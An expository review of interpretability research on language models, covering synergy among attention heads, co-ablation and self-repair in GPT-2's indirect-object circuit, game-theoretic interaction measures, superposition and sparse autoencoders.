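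The three choices of heads made no significant difference in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate written solutions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain this with earlier research suggesting that supervised training encourages memorisation and reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. They argue that a model can store memorised facts anywhere but needs the synergistic core to generalise. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the supervised version used a different set of problems, OpenMathInstruct-2, so the data changed along with the training method. The reinforcement learning runs were also trained and tested on problems from the same benchmark, which is a mild test of generalisation. The researchers lacked the computing power to go beyond fine-tuning, so it is still unknown whether updating synergistic heads would help during a model's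 original training.

Many studies have removed middle layers, or trained models to skip them, with little loss in performance, which is evidence against the claim that these layers are crucial. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that those studies may have used tasks that don't require much integration. Earlier work on skipping and merging layers gives this some support, since performance held up on most tasks but fell on multi-step mathematics. But long calculations are sensitive to small errors of any kind, so this isn't specific evidence for integration. A direct test would remove the same heads and compare performance on easy and hard tasks of similar length. The six categories of prompts would be a natural starting point, although Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recommend larger standard benchmarks for future work.

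### A second group finds the same pattern

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, also found that synergy peaked in the middle layers. They used only ten questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but let the models write up to 2,048 tokens on each. In Qwen3-8B, their main example, synergy dominated in layers 11 to 23. They saw similar patterns in four other models, though the synergistic region began earlier in the smaller Qwen3-4B.

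This makes it unlikely that the first result depended on the particular sixty prompts. It doesn't settle what the scores mean, because Zhang and colleagues also reduced each head to the length of its output, analysed only pairs, and used minimum mutual information with a Gaussian estimator. They scored the MLP layers separately and found a different profile across depth, so the peak may be a property of attention heads and not of the whole model.

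The two groups now disagree about how language models relate to the brain. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues described language models as a form of "brain-like intelligence". In a later version, with a new title, they describe their claims as purely computational and say they are not arguing that language models and brains are biologically equivalent. This position is more defensible, because a similar profile of scores is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

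Their interventions improve on the earlier ones in some respects. They removed heads in three orders (most synergistic first, most redundant first, and random) and left the first and last layers untouched. Accuracy on GSM8K again fell fastest when the synergistic heads were removed first and slowest when the redundant ones were. Excluding the first and last layers removes the most obvious effect of depth, but heads near the middle still differ from heads near the ends in many ways besides synergy.

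Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the middle layers represent abstract rules. They wrote short sequences of words that follow patterns such as ABBA, using two vocabularies with no words in common. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" follow the same rule. They trained a linear probe on sequences from one vocabulary to identify the rule from what a layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other vocabulary, so it couldn't succeed by recognising the words. The probe was most accurate in roughly the same middle region, which is good evidence that one can decode the rule there. But the probe used the output of whole layers, so the result connects rules with depth, not with the synergistic heads in particular.

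In another experiment, they subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer and recomputed only that later layer. Its output tended to change most when the contribution came from the middle of the model. This shows that later layers depend on the middle layers' contributions, which is a step towards evidence of downstream use. It doesn't show what information the later layers use, and the changes could also be an effect of giving them an unusual input.

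The work on synergistic heads clearly establishes only one of the five grades of evidence, causal effect, by showing that damaging these heads changes the output. There is some evidence of necessity, but only for large groups of heads and mainly for mathematics. Specificity has not been shown because the experiments lack controls for depth. Nobody has decoded anything from the heads' interactions either, so researchers have not yet used the ranking to identify a summary representation whose use they could test. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest calculating synergy for individual tokens, finding the moments when particular heads seem to combine information, and looking for circuits there.

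### Decomposing what a model reads and writes

The synergy scores in the studies of attention heads measure information about the heads' own later activity. They are harder to interpret than the scores in the vision-language study by Xiu and colleagues, which measure what the image and text together reveal about the model's own answer.

On the two benchmarks where models relied heavily on synergy, those with more synergy also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.75 across the 26 models. On the other two benchmarks, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.43. When Xiu and colleagues removed the images, models with more synergy tended to lose more accuracy, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.74 on the first two benchmarks and 0.46 and 0.40 on the others. They treat this as a validation, but the two measurements are closely related because they had already estimated what the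 text alone contributes by replacing the image with noise and recording how the answers changed.

They also tracked synergy through the layers of several models by applying the unembedding matrix to the intermediate states, a technique called the logit lens. Synergy usually appeared in the middle-to-late layers, often weakened afterwards, and then jumped at the last layer. They interpret the jump as the point where the model decisively fuses image and text. Alternatively, the unembedding matrix may suit the last layer best, so that information the model combined earlier becomes readable only there. For two of the models, the logit lens gave no meaningful intermediate predictions.

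This result does not contradict the peak among attention heads, because the two analyses use different sources and targets. In LLaVA-1.5, image-text synergy stayed low while training adjusted only the connection between the image encoder and the language model, then rose when the language model itself began training on questions about images. Xiu and colleagues describe their findings as correlational, and the decomposition does not identify which components combine image and text.

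Halder and colleagues work with the model's written reasoning instead of its internal states. Their method, SLIDER, has another language model rewrite a problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers, keeping the steps the same. A small text-embedding model then converts three things into vectors: the current step, all the text before it, and the final answer. After sorting the vectors into ten clusters each, they compute the decomposition from how often the clusters occur together. A step counts as repetitive if this index is positive:

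Red − η · max{ Un(current step), Syn }

The constant η is at least 1. On a benchmark with human-checked labels for redundant steps, the index was right 61.9% of the time, about 10 percentage points better than comparing the steps' embeddings directly.

SLIDER needs only text, so Halder and colleagues could apply it to GPT-4.1, whose weights OpenAI has not released. For the same reason, SLIDER provides no direct evidence about what happens inside a model. Two written steps can be synergistic even if the model computed the answer before writing either of them, and a repetitive step may still contribute to the computation.

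The method may help shorten reasoning, since a model fine-tuned on less repetitive solutions wrote shorter ones with little change in accuracy. The correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 on GSM8K between the length of a model's reasoning and its repetitiveness are weaker evidence than they look, because the measure of repetitiveness counts repetitive steps, and longer reasoning usually has more steps to count. The synergy values also depend heavily on the number of clusters. For one step in one problem, synergy rose from 0.12 bits with 10 clusters to 0.22 with 15 and 0.34 with 20, although the current step's unique information remained the largest part each time.

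## Finding joint effects by removing components together

Information decomposition uses recorded activations, so it can't show what a model would do without the components it scores. Ablation can, but researchers usually ablate one component at a time, which is misleading when components work jointly. A search that tests each head separately will discard both heads in a redundant pair. If the output needs two heads together, removing either one destroys it, so adding their separate effects counts the same loss twice.

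### The interaction between two components

The remedy is to remove the components separately, then together, and compare the losses:

interaction(A, B) = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B)

A loss here is the intact model's output, such as the score of the right answer, minus its output after the removal. Suppose both components are on (1) in the intact model, and removing a component sets it to 0. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both are on, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is on, and the additive pair outputs their average.

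| System | Intact output | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Additive pair | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the AND gate, removing either component eliminates the output, so removing the other has no further effect. In the OR gate, either component can produce the output alone, so the output is lost only when both are removed.

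Information decomposition gives the same result for these two gates. If the inputs are independent fair bits, the AND gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time and the OR gate three quarters of the time, so both outputs have an entropy of 0.81 bits. For either gate, one input alone provides 0.31 bits about the output, and the two together provide all 0.81. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere turns an AND gate into an OR gate, so any measure that doesn't depend on which value is labeled 0 and which is labeled 1 must give both gates the same result. Ablation does depend on the labels, because it treats 1 as "working" and 0 as "removed".

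The exclusive-or shows how much the two approaches can differ. Its information is purely synergistic, but when both bits are on, the interaction is +2, the same sign as for two interchangeable components. This is because removing either bit raises the output from 0 to 1, while removing both leaves it at 0. When only one bit is on, the interaction is zero.

### One word for both signs

A researcher can also start with both components removed and restore them. Restoring one input of an AND gate gains nothing and restoring both gains 1, so the joint gain is 1 more than the sum of the separate gains. For an OR gate it is 1 less. With the rest of the model held fixed, this calculation uses the same four outputs as the removal formula and always gives the opposite sign. Papers follow both conventions, and "synergy" has ended up on both sides:

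- Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, remove attention heads and MLP units from medical language models. They call a joint loss above the sum "synergy" and one below it "redundancy", so an OR gate would count as synergistic.
- *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), on a model trained on data from individual cells, uses the same naming.
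- Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use the removal formula too, but they call the result an interaction and treat positive values as a sign of backup components. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) likewise describes non-additive damage from removing groups of heads as the signature of redundancy.
- Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, measure gains from restoring heads. For them, an AND gate is synergistic and an OR gate redundant.
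- Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative or Competitive?*, also measure gains. They call positive values cooperation and negative values competition.
- Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use both signs. Their interaction between a component and the rest of the model is positive for an AND gate, while their interaction between two removed components is positive for an OR gate.

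The choice of names for these effects influences the conclusions. In the single-cell model, removing two features from the same biological pathway did less damage than the sum of the separate removals for all 20 pairs, and the median ratio of joint to summed damage was 0.74. The paper reports no "synergy" and takes this as evidence of redundancy. But an AND gate also produces losses below the sum, so the result doesn't show that one feature could replace the other.

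### The indirect-object circuit

Most of the detailed evidence comes from one circuit in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in 2023 to a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these, including the "duplicate-token" and "induction" heads, detect that "John" is repeated. "S-inhibition" heads (S is for the subject, John) move this information to the final position, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". "Name-mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

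Researchers measure performance by the margin, which is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". The circuit became the standard test bed because researchers can check a new method's results against the documented roles of its heads. These heads include eight backup name movers, which take over when the main ones are missing. The drawback is that the test bed covers only one small model completing sentences built from templates.

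### Patching in two directions

Activation patching can run in either direction. Noising runs the model on the normal prompt and swaps in one component's activation from a corrupted prompt. Denoising runs it on the corrupted prompt and restores one component's normal activation. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between the two to sort the connections in a circuit into AND, OR and ADDER gates.

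Noising finds the inputs to an AND gate because corrupting either one breaks the output. Denoising misses them because restoring one input has no effect while the other is still corrupted. The reverse is true for an OR gate. An ADDER gate sums its inputs, so both methods find them. Connections that only noising finds are therefore AND, those that only denoising finds are OR, and those that both find are ADDER. Running both searches takes only about twice the work of an ordinary search.

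Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, and Chen and colleagues show that the resulting circuits can be incomplete. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour on its own, which requires only one branch of each OR gate. They call it complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour, which requires every branch. A method that looks for the smallest faithful circuit will therefore leave out the other branches, which serve as backups. When they applied their own method to language models, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates joined paths for different functions that the task needed.

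The classification depends on how the two searches are calibrated. If one is stricter, some additive connections will appear on only one list and look like AND or OR gates. Chen and colleagues introduce a misalignment score to detect this. Their claim that the three gates can represent any circuit is too strong, because switching an input on never lowers the output of any of the three, so no combination of them can produce an exclusive-or.

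Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the gap between the two directions more generally by proving that a component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus an interaction with everything that bypasses it in the residual stream. This interaction depends on how far changing the prompt moves the component, how far it moves the rest of the stream, and how curved the later computation is between those points. The interaction is zero if the later layers just add the two changes.

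In practice, the difference between noising and denoising is often large. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, both methods ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.92. When it used three different names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Neither ranking is the correct one, because each misses heads that the other finds. Noising gave low scores to the backup name movers, while denoising gave near-zero scores to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads, whose signals matter only if later heads are working.

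Scores for single components also fail to predict the effect of removing large groups. Removing the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the margin by 4.7, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit gone, the other 118 heads push the model towards the wrong name. Tests on small transformers compiled from known programs could easily miss such effects, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no interaction in 99 of 129 such transformers.

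### Every subset of ten heads

Aghilar and colleagues took ten heads from the circuit and tested all 1,024 subsets, keeping the heads in the subset and replacing the outputs of the others with their averages. For each head, this gives the change in the margin from adding it to each of the 512 combinations of the other nine. They summarise these changes with three numbers:

unique = smallest gain in any combination

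redundant = gain when the other nine are off − smallest gain

synergistic = largest gain − gain when the other nine are off

Head 10.0 (layer 10, head 0, counting from zero) is a name mover. Restoring it while the other nine heads were off lowered the margin by 0.24, but adding it to the most favourable combination raised the margin by 0.78. The difference, 1.02, is its synergy. Name mover 9.9 and previous-token head 4.11 also had almost no effect alone, but their synergies were 0.59 and 0.46. Aghilar and colleagues describe these heads as nearly invisible to ordinary patching.

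This is true only of patching that restores heads. The single-head score comes from adding one head while nine are missing. A name mover restored without the S-inhibition heads lacks much of the signal about which name to avoid, so it should score low. The experiment is good evidence that these heads depend on others, as in an AND gate, but it doesn't show that removing one of them from the intact model would have little effect.

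The synergy score takes the largest of 512 gains, so it can never be negative, and a single unusual combination can make it high. The score also depends on which other heads are in the analysis. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the method to 26 heads, the synergy of head 9.9 rose from 0.59 to 2.56, and the solo gain of S-inhibition head 8.6 fell from 0.47 to 0.02.

For pairs of heads, Aghilar and colleagues report the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy found in any combination of the other heads. Induction and S-inhibition heads had an average synergy of 0.38 and almost no redundancy. Duplicate-token and induction heads had a redundancy of 0.23 and no synergy, which makes sense if both detect the repeated name. They also conclude that heads with the same role are mainly redundant, but in their ten-head results, name movers had more synergy with one another than redundancy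 (0.27 against 0.17), and so did S-inhibition heads (0.20 against 0.04). With 26 heads, redundancy was slightly higher than synergy in both groups.

### Self-repair and backup heads

Gong and colleagues got the clearest OR-like result by removing the three main name movers and the eight backups. The intact model's margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
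| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all the heads in one group causes a loss close to the sum of their individual losses. Removing both groups causes a far larger loss than the sum of the two groups' separate losses. If each group counts as one component, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. Removing all eleven heads still leaves about half of the margin, so the two groups are not a complete OR gate.

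The name movers directly add 2.52 to the margin in the intact model, but removing them has a small effect because later components compensate for much of the loss, which is called self-repair. When the name movers are removed, the direct contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the remaining 133 heads rises from −0.77 to +0.39. By these figures, heads outside the list of backups account for about half of the compensation.

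Self-repair has several known mechanisms. Backup heads attend more to the right name when the main name movers haven't already written it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied "negative" heads, which normally lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted. When those earlier heads are removed, the negative heads suppress the name less, and two of them explained 39% of the self-repair in this circuit. The third mechanism is normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before later layers use it, so removing one contribution can change the size of all the others.

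Self-repair also occurs outside this task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed heads one at a time from Pythia-1B while running it on a million tokens of ordinary text. The model compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but a small, noticeable effect remained.

To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen primary set removed. They then rank heads by how much the effect grows:

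growth(u) = size of u's effect with the primary set removed − size of u's effect in the intact model

Both inputs of an OR gate score high on this measure, since removing one makes the other essential. An input of an AND gate scores negative because it no longer matters once the other is removed. With the three name movers as the primary set, the measure ranked a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time. Ranking by single ablations did so 60% of the time, barely better than chance. The measure did less well at the top of the list, where the first eight places included four of the eight backups and the first twenty included six.

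The controls are more thorough than those for the synergistic core. All the backups are in the last three layers, but the method still scored 91% when Gong and colleagues compared only heads from those layers. They also searched for other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage at a similar depth, and the score was about 40% with these as the primary set. Testing against the documented backups is slightly circular, because Wang and colleagues also found them by removing name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list from attention patterns and weights in the intact model, and the method scored higher on it, at 98%.

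They also tested whether the backups' response matters by removing the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs, so that the backups were present but couldn't react. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which is direct evidence that the change in the backups' outputs supports the answer in the damaged model.

Outside this circuit, the evidence is weaker. Growth agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests across four kinds of primary set, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads selected by the method to the removed set did more damage than adding random heads. In five of the eight, it also did more damage than adding the next-strongest induction heads, which is a harder comparison. The method also needs a primary set as input, so it can't discover a circuit from scratch.

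### What a null result means

If a researcher removes a summary representation and sees no change, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, because the model may have self-repaired, as the three name movers illustrate. Gong and colleagues prove that no measurement of single components in the intact model, including single ablation, can always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

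Researchers would have stronger evidence that a model doesn't use a representation if they also checked whether later components change when it is removed. If those components change, they were responding to the representation or to something that depends on it, even if the answer stayed the same. Researchers could also repeat the test with likely backup components removed. Since repair is usually incomplete, a precise measurement over many texts can detect a remaining effect that a few dozen prompts would miss.

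Co-ablation can also overstate a head's role in the intact model, because a head may become important only after others are removed. For example, the backup head 10.6 directly adds 0.07 to the margin normally and 0.21 when the name movers are removed. Co-ablation shows that this head can compensate for the missing name movers, but it contributes little when they are present.

### What to put in the gap

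Researchers can replace a removed component's output with zeros, with its average (mean ablation) or with its output on another text (resample ablation), and this choice can create or erase an interaction. For example, an AND gate that computes max(0, A + B − 1) outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Replacing A, B or both with zero lowers the output by 1 each time, so the interaction is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. If each input is 1 in half of all texts and 0 in the rest, its mean is 0.5. Mean ablation then lowers the output by 0.5 for either input alone and by 1 for both, so the interaction is zero and the gate looks additive. For an OR gate that computes min(1, A + B), mean ablation doesn't lower the output at all, even when both inputs are replaced.

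*The Communication Map of a Transformer* uses mean ablation and calls it the conservative choice, because keeping a component's average output avoids the damage of deleting a constant that later layers rely on. But mean ablation can also hide a real dependence, as with the two gates. Resampling uses outputs that the component actually produces, though it can insert misleading content, such as another person's name. In activation patching, the replacement outputs come from the corrupted prompt, which is why the two rankings of heads agreed for swapped names and diverged for three different names.

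Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backups with each replacement. Ranking by single ablations scored 60% with zeros, 75% with means and 69% with resampled outputs, while ranking by growth scored 94%, 97% and 96% respectively. Comparing two states of the model seems to cancel some of the arbitrary effect of the replacement, at least for this ranking. The size of an interaction still depends on the replacement, so it is meaningful only when the replacement is stated. Aghilar and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement defines the quantity they estimate.

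### Larger groups and game theory

As more heads are removed together, there are soon too many combinations to test. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of any size. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. Gong and colleagues' method took roughly 2,000 runs, which needed six minutes on one GPU. At that speed, testing every pair of Llama's heads would take about a day, and testing every triple would take about a year.

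The method avoids this by removing the whole primary set at once. The change in a head's effect then equals the sum of all its interactions with that set, whether in pairs or larger groups, but doesn't reveal which interactions contributed. In the indirect-object circuit, a version that used only pairwise interactions scored 93% instead of 94% and needed twice as many runs.

Game theory provides other ways to summarize joint effects, treating components as players and the model's output as the reward. A player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the reward, taken over all the orders in which the players could join. Shapley interaction indices extend this to pairs by averaging a pair's interaction over different combinations of the other players. A pair may score close to zero even though its components reinforce each other in some combinations and duplicate each other in others.

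Aghilar and colleagues prove a sharper limit on pairwise indices for a model that computes whether an odd number of three bits are 1. Some indices give zero for every pair, as pairwise information scores do. Others spread the three-way interaction over the pairs as values of plus or minus ¼, which suggests pairwise effects that don't exist. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that one signed number per pair can't represent unique, redundant and synergistic contributions. In this example, the indices also fall short because they stop at pairs, since a single number for all three bits captures the interaction exactly.

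Qu and colleagues use the Harsanyi dividend, which keeps a separate term for each group of players:

dividend(S) = Σ over subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · reward(T)

For two heads, the dividend is the reward with both, minus the reward with each alone, plus the reward with neither. To limit the number of groups, they treated heads that share the same keys and values as one unit, which left eight units and 256 groups per layer. They "removed" heads by making them attend almost equally to all tokens. In the Llama and Qwen models, most groups had dividends near zero, a few had large positive dividends, and some had negative ones.

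Negative dividends, which Qu and colleagues interpret as competition between heads, can also come from redundancy. If either of two heads is enough on its own, as in an OR gate, their dividend is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Qu and colleagues also found the group with the highest dividend in each layer and evened out the attention of the other heads, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight classification tasks from 66.5% to 77.0%. This improvement doesn't show that the heads were competing. Each game covers a single layer, so the method can't detect cooperation across layers, such as the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 steering the name movers in layers 9 and 10.

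## Packing many features into one vector

Removing attention heads shows which heads depend on each other, but not what information is in the vectors they read and write. Each of these vectors may hold many features. Most methods for separating a vector into features assume superposition, meaning that the vector stores more features than it has dimensions.

### Five features in two dimensions

The standard illustration is a toy model that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. It takes a list x of feature values, compresses it into a shorter vector h, and tries to recover the list:

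h = W x

output = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b) = ReLU(Wᵀ W x + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. To read a feature back, the model takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, adds a bias and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to bring the output as close as possible to x.

Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so a model with five features must either drop three of them or let directions overlap. When features are rarely active, trained models can keep all five by arranging the directions as a regular pentagon, 72° apart. If each direction has length 1, the dot product is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for any other pair. These numbers are the interference, or how much one active feature shows up in the readout of another. Here is what happens when the active features have the value 1 and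 the bias is −0.31:

| Active features | Readouts of features 1 to 5 | After the bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, ReLU removes the negative interference and the bias removes the positive interference, although the bias also shrinks the true value to 0.69. When features 1 and 3 are both active, their directions add up to a vector exactly along direction 2, so the model misses both and outputs feature 2, which is absent. A better decoder wouldn't help, because feature 2 alone, with a value of 0.62, produces the same h.

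Sparsity makes it rare for features that share dimensions to be active at the same time. If there are five features and each is independently active 2% of the time, only 4% of the inputs with any active feature have two or more. If each is active half the time, 84% do, and the interference from sharing dimensions outweighs the benefit of representing more features.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the known limits of this arrangement. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of different vectors sum to at least n(n − m)/m. For five features in two dimensions, the minimum is 7.5, which the pentagon reaches.

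Whether a stored feature is readable also depends on the decoder. Suppose a model stores two features in a single number, h = x₁ − x₂, where each is 0 or 1. ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both are active. But a linear readout can explain at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore do poorly on a feature the model has stored quite precisely.

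The difference grows with the number of features that are active at once. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a vector's width must grow almost as fast as k² for one fixed linear map to read every combination of k active features, but only as fast as k for a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each vector. An outside decoder could therefore recover features that the model's own next layer can't read accurately in a single linear step.

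### Sparse autoencoders

In a trained language model, nobody knows the feature values or their directions. A sparse autoencoder estimates both from a large sample of activations. For an activation a, its encoder computes a value for each entry in a dictionary, and its decoder adds up the entries' directions:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · a + cᵢ)

â = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Training chooses the encoder vectors eᵢ, the decoder directions dᵢ and the biases to minimise

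loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second pushes most of the values to zero by penalising activity, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink the penalty by using tiny values and very long directions.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed that this works on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token. One entry responded to both descriptions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

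The loss depends only on the activations at one layer, not on anything the model does afterwards. As with a probe, success shows that an outside method can decode something from those activations. Templeton and colleagues also changed the values of some features, which altered the model's behaviour in ways that fit the features' interpretations. This is evidence that those features have causal effects, but it doesn't establish that later components normally use their directions. Templeton and colleagues write that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

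An autoencoder can score well on the usual evaluations without having found the directions in which the model stores its features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues constrained autoencoders so that their directions barely moved from random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### What a sum of directions can miss

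A dictionary of added directions suits compressed storage because the residual stream is itself a sum of everything that components have written to it. If features are rare, a few entries should be enough to describe any one vector. However, some quantities are not among the directions being added.

Suppose a model stores two bits, A and B, along perpendicular directions, and the answer depends on their exclusive-or, meaning whether they differ. Two dictionary entries, one for each bit, reconstruct all four states perfectly. Neither entry represents the exclusive-or, and adding one that does would not reduce the reconstruction error.

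The sparsity penalty can also produce entries for combinations that the model never computed. When both bits are on, separate entries for A and B add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty (before multiplying by λ), while a single entry that points between them adds only √2 ≈ 1.41. So if the dictionary has room, training can produce separate entries for "only A", "only B" and "both". The loss doesn't depend on whether the model itself combines the bits.

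Curves cause a similar problem. Suppose a model represents the hour as a point on a circle, like a clock face. Four entries that point up, right, down and left can reconstruct every hour, with one o'clock as 0.87 of "up" plus 0.50 of "right". The ratio of the two coefficients then gives the hour, and no single entry represents it. With twelve entries, each hour gets its own direction and the penalty falls from 1.37 to 1, but the result looks like twelve unrelated features. The list doesn't show that one o'clock is next to two o'clock, or that the model could add hours by rotating the vector. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some quantities in language models lie along curves and that some concepts span several dimensions, though nobody knows how common this is.

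Even a complete dictionary of features would not separate those that matter for reasoning from the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) finds that only a small set of representations, those in the J-space, support verbal report and flexible reasoning. Much more of the model's processing is automatic.

### Errors, splits and training runs

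The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. A more practical test is to replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measure how much worse its predictions become. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that doing this at one layer with the best autoencoders of the time made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Many papers made the damage look small by reporting the increase in loss on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further improvement takes more computing power as the loss falls. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, broadly agreed but replied that converting loss into computing power is difficult because the right scaling curve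 is hard to find.

Another fault is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones, as with the hours on the clock. This makes it hard to count a model's features. In the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, 2%, 35% and 65% of the entries were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. The number of live entries still rose from about 1 million to 2.7 million to 12 million. Some of the new entries probably represent rarer concepts that the smallest dictionary missed, and others may be pieces of features it already had, but the count doesn't show how many there are of each kind.

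McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared dictionaries from nine versions of Pythia-70m trained from different random initial weights. The dictionaries' decoder directions looked nearly the same. 98% of entries had a match in the other dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. Yet a dictionary trained on one version reconstructed another version's activations worse than predicting their mean would. After McCann rotated the second model's activations to align with the first's, the same dictionary explained 85 to 99% of the variance. McCann concludes that the models compute the same function in coordinates that differ by an essentially random rotation.

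The successful rotation is good evidence that the models share a geometry, but it makes the matching decoder directions hard to explain. A random rotation in Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions would leave almost every direction nearly perpendicular to its original position. Even the best match among thousands of unrelated directions would typically have a cosine below 0.2. If the models do differ by a rotation, the match of 0.91 or more must come from something other than shared features. The dictionaries may have started from the same random directions and moved little during training, as in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues. Whatever the cause, similar decoder directions are poor evidence that two models represent the same things.

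### Can neurons compute in superposition?

Superposition concerns storage. A layer might also compute more functions than it has neurons if each function uses several neurons and each neuron serves several functions. Computing functions this way seems harder than storing features. Shi and colleagues report that a vector can represent n yes-or-no features with a number of dimensions proportional to log n. But for certain families of logical functions, a network with m neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of m²/log m functions.

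In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a toy problem in which a network with 50 neurons must output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. The inputs are usually zero and otherwise lie between −1 and 1. A single ReLU neuron can handle one input perfectly, so the naive solution computes 50 outputs and ignores the rest. When an input is nonzero, ignoring its output gives an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, apparently by computing in superposition.

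Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation. The original network stored its inputs as nearly perpendicular random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and a residual connection carried them around the neurons to the output. Since the directions overlapped slightly, each output also received traces of other inputs, which the neurons could reduce the loss by cancelling. Bhagat and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training a single layer of neurons on the target

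y = ReLU(x) + M x

where M, the mixing matrix, contains the corrections for these overlaps. They trained networks with the original kind of M, with a random M and with no M at all. On sparse inputs, the networks without M never beat the naive loss. With a random M, the loss fell as its entries grew, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03. When they took a network that had beaten the naive loss and continued its training without M, it went straight back to the naive loss. The neurons also read and wrote mostly within the 50-dimensional subspace associated with the largest eigenvalues of M.

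These results strongly suggest that the network gained by correcting the mixing rather than by computing extra ReLUs. This explanation is incomplete, because the weights Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M alone beat the naive loss but didn't match the trained network. They didn't recalculate the naive loss for targets that include M, so comparisons with 0.083 are exact only when M is zero. This doesn't weaken the main result, which comes from the networks without M.

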